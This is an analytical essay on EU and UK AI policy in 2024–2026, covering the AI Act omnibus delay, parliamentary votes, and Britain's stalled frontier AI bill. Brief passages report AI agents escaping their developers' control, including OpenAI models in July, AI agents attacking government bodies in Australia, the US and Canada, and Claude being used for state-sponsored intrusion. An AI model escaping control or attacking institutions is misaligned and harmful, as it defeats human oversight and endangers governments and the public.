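Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, gave the competitiveness argument much more authority in September 2024. In *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report for the Commission, he said that American developers had built about 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017. He called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year across the economy. He also complained that the EU had around 100 laws on technology, and cited the AI Act's computing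 threshold as an example of a rule that could hold companies back.

Draghi blamed much more than regulation, including fragmented markets, expensive energy and a shortage of capital for growing companies, much as Anu Bradford had. A politician could therefore cite him to support cutting rules, spending more or both, though cutting rules costs less.

The following February, Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris. US Vice President JD Vance said there that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, rejected the idea that the United States and China had already won the AI race. She promised to cut red tape, but she defended the AI Act, which contains safety requirements, with the same argument against a patchwork of laws that is used in Washington. The Act, she said, gave companies one set of rules instead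 of 27.

She also announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. The 2022 proposal would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the text. Officials must have prepared the programme before Vance's speech, although the date made the withdrawal look like a concession to him. They may still have expected American objections. The proposal would not have required anyone to test or secure a model, so its withdrawal is stronger evidence about the EU's willingness to impose new burdens on companies than about its support for safety requirements.

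### How the Commission reopened the Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, which are uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

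That September, Draghi called for pausing the next stage, the rules on high-risk systems. On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying those rules in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Commission had changed its position on high-risk systems in under five months.

Parliament's committees approved an amended version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, on 18 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Later that month the full Parliament backed it by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May, and the committees approved it by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions, on 2 June (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). Parliament's final vote, on 16 June, was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

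Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, led the work for one of the two committees. "We have over-regulated Europe," she told Parliament, according to Brussels Signal (2026). She said the law was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that technology companies would be built in Europe and stay there. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led for the other committee, instead said the aim was legal certainty, with longer deadlines but the Act's structure intact, in remarks published in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian socialist, wanted Europe to follow its own model, combining competitiveness with protecting fundamental rights, Fakti.bg reported.

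According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, all but one of the 168 voting members of the European People's Party supported the final text, as did 88 per cent of the socialists and 76 per cent of the Greens and their allies. The Left mostly voted against it. These votes do not fit a simple division between members who feared foreign rivals and members who did not.

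The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) had invoked the race most directly. At the committee stage, the group said the text was a step in the right direction but fell short of what Europe needed "to remain competitive in the global AI race". In June, 13 of its 75 voting members supported the final version and 62 abstained. The ECR and two other groups on the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Some abstainers may have wanted more deregulation, while others may have disliked the greater powers the law gave the Commission.

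French MEPs were even less supportive. Only 7 of the 73 who voted backed the text, although President Macron had been the most prominent critic of the original Act. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that French liberals and socialists largely abstained, as did many members further right. Macron's warning about America and China is therefore a poor predictor of how French MEPs voted.

The law also banned AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A Green MEP who disliked the delay might have voted for the text to get that ban, so the result measures support for the package rather than for postponement alone.

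### What changed and what did not

The Council gave its approval on 29 June. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. These are the main dates:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
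| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on content from generative AI already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Because of the delay, someone whose job application an AI system rejects in early 2027 will not be protected by rules on data quality and human oversight that should already have applied. The omnibus also made some permanent changes. AI in machinery now has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, and some exemptions for small companies now extend to slightly larger ones.

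But the omnibus did not change the main duties on frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, which does this work.

Fear of losing the race to build frontier models does not easily explain this decision. A legislator with that fear should have postponed the duties to test and secure those models before postponing the rules on hiring software. Draghi had criticised the computing threshold in particular. European companies had asked for a pause that covered general-purpose models, but the Commission and Parliament granted one only for high-risk systems.

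The pattern fits a concern for the competitiveness of the European economy as a whole much better. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and software companies across Europe would have had to comply with the high-risk rules. The largest general-purpose models come mainly from the United States and China, so delaying the rules on them would have helped Europe's rivals at least as much as its own developers. A European legislator could consistently support relief for domestic companies and keep the rules on foreign ones.

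### Late standards and American pressure

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but companies need an agreed way to measure accuracy and show that they comply. The European bodies writing the standards missed their 2025 deadline. For general-purpose models, a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 already served much of this purpose, and OpenAI and other developers had signed it.

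Late standards would therefore explain why legislators delayed one set of duties and kept the other, even if Europe had no foreign rivals. They do not explain why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which give companies the full delay even if the standards arrive early. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once the standards were available, with final deadlines in case they were not. Late standards also do not explain why legislators permanently removed duties on machinery.

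The rules on general-purpose models may also have survived because developers had already softened them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the code, and reports that Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025. Companies have less reason to fight for the delay of a rule they find acceptable. The duties had also applied for almost a year by the time the omnibus became law, and legislators find it easier to postpone a rule before companies have begun to comply. But the enforcement powers had not yet started, and legislators could have delayed those.

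The influence of American trade pressure is harder to assess. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that they should change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Lutnick spoke five days after the Commission had proposed the omnibus, but Trump's earlier threats could have influenced the proposal.

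The duties on general-purpose models survived even though many of them fall on American companies, which suggests that Washington did not dictate the changes. Their survival does not show that American pressure had no effect, because Lutnick and Trump may have cared more about EU laws on online platforms and competition. The pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act without determining which parts changed.

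For legislators in Brussels, the United States is a competitor that can also bargain with them, whereas China is a competitor that members of Congress talk about. MEPs who resent American pressure may defend a safety requirement as a matter of sovereignty, even if they think it is expensive.

The Commission's change of position between July and November 2025 is the best evidence that something persuaded it. Draghi's speech, the American threats and the late standards all fell within or close to that period, and officials had reason to take each seriously. The competitiveness argument had more visible influence here than on Gavin Newsom's decisions in California, since Kokalari and the Commission openly gave it as a reason. The late standards gave people who did not accept the competitiveness argument, such as many of the Greens, a different reason to agree to a delay.

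### The leaders meet in Dublin

On 13 November 2026 the heads of the EU's national governments met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, said the discussion would focus on how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

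The leaders were to discuss competitiveness and sovereignty first, then risks, safety and international rules. *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes this two-part agenda as reflecting tensions in EU policy. Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, both spoke to the leaders.

A note prepared for the leaders warned that Europe relied on outside providers for key parts of its AI, including chips, cloud services and advanced models (EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026)). The warning concerned the United States at least as much as China. Carolan points to a dispute from the previous month, when Elon Musk's company SpaceX throttled Ukraine's drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said this left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Relying on a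 foreign supplier is therefore a security question for a government, even when the supplier comes from an allied country.

The leaders' answers mostly involved money. Von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) costing around €30 billion, and would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Macron asked for more investment and faster decisions, and wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. None of these proposals depended on another delay to the AI Act.

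Safety had also become harder to present as an obstacle to growth. The meeting followed a year of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. These may have strengthened support for the duties on frontier models, but they can't fully explain why those duties survived the omnibus, because the best-known escape, of OpenAI's models in July, came after Parliament's final vote. Costa told reporters in Dublin that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed", and stressed the need for supervision. His argument tied safety to competitiveness, since companies and public bodies may not adopt AI that they consider unsafe.

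The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, when they may know more about funding, which has been a greater obstacle than the Act to at least one of their projects, the gigafactories. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the gigafactories had stalled because governments disagreed over competitiveness spending in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which postponing more of the Act would not resolve.

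## The United Kingdom's delayed frontier AI bill

Labour won Britain's general election in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech later that month, which set out its planned laws, the new government said it would seek to legislate requirements for those developers. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill. Britain, like the EU, is behind the United States and China in AI. But its market is much smaller than the EU's, and its government relies on American companies to voluntarily let it examine their newest models.

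### What happened to the promise

The King's Speech was vaguer than the manifesto, since it named no bill and gave no date. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had hoped to publish a short bill before Christmas requiring companies to submit large models for government testing, but had delayed it until at least the summer, partly to align with the Trump administration. That June the newspaper reported that ministers had delayed legislation again, until the next session of Parliament, and planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

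When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked for the bill's timetable and asked whether it would require evaluations of frontier models before release. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation", according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament.

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, although the government had promised to impose duties on frontier developers. It announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let companies in general try out new products under relaxed rules, much like the sandbox Ted Cruz had proposed in the US Senate. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned that successful trials could lead ministers to set laws aside permanently.

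Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked on 4 June why the policy had changed. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, so the government preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use" (Hansard, 2026). She defended the new policy but did not explain why it had replaced the old one. AI already had many uses in 2024, and rules on how banks or hospitals use AI do not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

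Pressure to legislate grew in the autumn, after reports that AI agents from American developers had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan, by then in new prime minister Andy Burnham's cabinet, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but the training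 is unlikely to be a crime.

Later in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause had evidently not become law by 18 November, when *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

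On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. His position is compatible with the October clause if ministers want the power to inspect a company that worries them without requiring tests of every new model.

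A private member's bill has got further than any government bill on the subject. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, proposed a bill that would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and require companies to appoint AI officers. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when the election was called, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. It deals more with AI across the economy than with frontier models. When Holmes opened the June 2026 debate, he answered the objections that it was too soon to legislate and that regulation prevents innovation, but he did not answer any objection about China.

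### Is an ally a rival?

British politicians have raised four separate worries about other countries. They are easiest to tell apart by imagining that Washington made safety testing compulsory.

| Worry | What Britain might lose | If Washington required testing |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind China | Military and economic strength | The worry would remain unless China did the same |
| Losing investment to the United States | Start-ups, data centres and jobs | It would shrink, because companies would face tests in both countries |
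| Falling out of step with Washington | Trade and diplomatic goodwill | Britain would have a reason to legislate too |
| Losing access to American models | New tools, and the chance to test them early | It would shrink, because companies would already be running tests |

The wish to stay aligned with Washington is therefore not rival-state framing, because it treats the United States as a partner to follow. It can support a strict rule as easily as a lenient one. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, used it to support a safety requirement in June 2026, when she told the Lords that President Trump had just compelled companies to submit frontier models for review and asked whether Britain would make testing compulsory too. The American reviews were in fact voluntary, similar to the testing Britain already had.

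Rivalry with China can still affect British policy indirectly, even if no British minister fears being overtaken. This would happen if American officials opposed safety rules because of China and British ministers delayed a bill to please them.

The case that this happened rests mainly on three events in February 2025, Trump's first full month back in office. On 11 February, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The government said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Fear of Chinese competition does not explain the refusal well, because China signed the declaration and it was not binding, so signing would not have burdened British developers.

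Three days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, its testing body, the AI Security Institute. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained in the December 2025 debate that the change moved attention from bias, discrimination and human rights to cybercrime, biological attacks and national security. The new name suited an administration in Washington that disliked talk of AI safety. But the institute kept studying the dangers of frontier models. It warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a report that December, which Lord Hunt quoted to the Lords the following month. The renaming is better evidence of how ministers wanted to present the institute than of a retreat from testing.

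The Guardian's report on the delayed bill is the strongest of the three because it gave alignment with the Trump administration as a reason for the delay. But it relied on unnamed Labour sources, and ministers had missed their pre-Christmas target before Trump took office.

There is less direct evidence about investment. Alexander said, "The US fears falling behind China; the UK fears impeding growth," and added that the British government pointed to Europe as a warning. Nobody in the June debate claimed that a British law would send investment to the United States in particular. Lord Black, a Conservative with interests in newspapers, argued that large companies would stay. The competition regulator had just imposed conditions on Google's search business, and Google had stayed and given publishers more control over their work in response.

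Some members thought the delay itself was bad for investment. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives in December 2025, said uncertainty about the government's plans was hurting business confidence. This is an argument for deciding quickly, whatever the decision.

### Members who cited foreign competition

Spencer also made the clearest case against relying on international restraint. He called the idea that hostile states would observe agreements on AI development "naive at best and dangerous at worst", and said Britain must not be "left behind". He wanted the country to develop its own capabilities quickly, and warned against copying the EU's approach. But he did not reject all regulation, and criticised Labour for failing to produce a plan.

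Lord Markham, another Conservative, went further in June 2026. He called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and recalled how a small Spanish army with better technology had defeated the Aztecs. He argued that Britain would be hampering itself unless every country and terrorist group accepted the same rules. Lord Young, also a Conservative, said that Britain was third in the "AI arms race" and that heavy regulation would put it at a disadvantage. He preferred a joint system with the United States based on the principles of the First Amendment, so he appealed both to competition and to alignment with the United States.

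The argument is weaker in Britain than in Washington because it assumes that a safety rule slows domestic developers, and most of the companies a frontier law would cover are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. If Narayan was right that Britain cannot build the most powerful systems, a duty to test them would hardly reduce its chances of doing so. Markham's fear of being "at the mercy of others" is a good reason to invest in British AI but a weaker reason to exempt foreign companies from tests.

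### Members who cited hostile states

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the December 2025 debate, drew the opposite conclusion from foreign threats. He said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude to spy on about 30 targets, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion by itself. He wanted an AI bill, and said Britain should keep the technology safe while the United States and China raced to build it. A British law could require companies selling in Britain to make their models harder to misuse, although it could not bind the hackers themselves.

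Lord Watson, a Labour peer, used a more general version of this argument in June 2026. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from the public because of its dangerous abilities, but he warned that a greedier company "or hostile actor" might not do the same. His example is a much stronger case for imposing a legal duty on companies than on hostile states, which would ignore it.

In a debate on 8 January 2026, Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, said that relying on a few foreign-owned technologies could leave Britain "unable to act as a sovereign state" (Hansard, 2026). She quoted the American government's promise to put "America first" and asked for a stronger and more independent AI Security Institute. Three weeks later Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, said Trump's government would probably "stand in the way" of international regulation (Hansard, 2026). She concluded that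 Britain should act alone and require companies to report on their AI. Both peers saw Washington's position as a reason for British rules, although ministers had reportedly held back because of it.

Open-weight models divided people in a similar way. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, warned that Chinese developers were releasing models that are easy to adopt and hard to control. It recommended new British laws and an international convention. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but stressed that no country could solve the problem alone.

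### The fear of losing access

By December 2026 Reynolds was giving a different reason for not legislating. He told the BBC that Britain might pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that much of the race was between the United States and China. China was part of his explanation of why Britain had little influence, but the loss he described would come from American companies withholding their products.

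Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could cause Britain's AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American tools. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords in June that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing.

But companies could also end voluntary access even if Parliament passed no law. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act if the institute disagrees with the company's safety assessment. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

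Experience elsewhere partly supports each of them. The EU and China already have binding rules of this kind, so Britain would not have to wait for a global agreement. But both markets are much bigger than Britain's, and a company might accept a delay for European customers that it would not accept for British customers alone.

### Changed minds or a changed timetable

There is little sign that the argument about foreign rivals changed members' minds. No one in the December 2025 or June 2026 debate reported giving up support for binding rules because of another country. Spencer and Markham defended the approach of the previous Conservative government, which had also avoided a frontier AI law. Other Conservatives, including Holmes and Harper, wanted legislation, though Harper wanted only a short law for existing regulators. Watson and Alexander pressed their own party's ministers to act, and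 Watson said that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful models.

Voters were not pushing the government to drop the bill either. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults conducted by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights in December 2025, found that 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10 per cent preferred voluntary guidelines. That question did not mention other countries. Clement-Jones cited a finding by the research body the Ada Lovelace Institute that 48 per cent of the public rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. This finding comes closer to testing the competition argument, and suggests that the public is less united when the question mentions competition.

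Ministers changed the policy itself as well as its timing. The bill slipped from 2024 to 2025, then to the next session, and was then left out of the King's Speech. Fear of China was probably not the main cause. In February 2024 a Lords committee had already warned that a narrow focus on AI safety would leave Britain behind its competitors, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), and Labour still made its promise that summer. After that, the US administration changed and Britain grew more dependent on models that only American companies could supply.

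Domestic reasons probably also contributed. The dispute over copyright had made any AI bill more complicated, and ministers badly wanted economic growth. In January 2026 Lloyd linked growth to safety, telling the Lords that leading the world in developing and using AI would "keep us safest of all", the Church Times reported.

MPs have not had to vote on a government bill devoted to frontier models, so nobody knows how many would have opposed one. Labour MPs could stay silent while ministers delayed, whether they accepted Reynolds's warning about access or thought he was wrong but did not want to embarrass the government.
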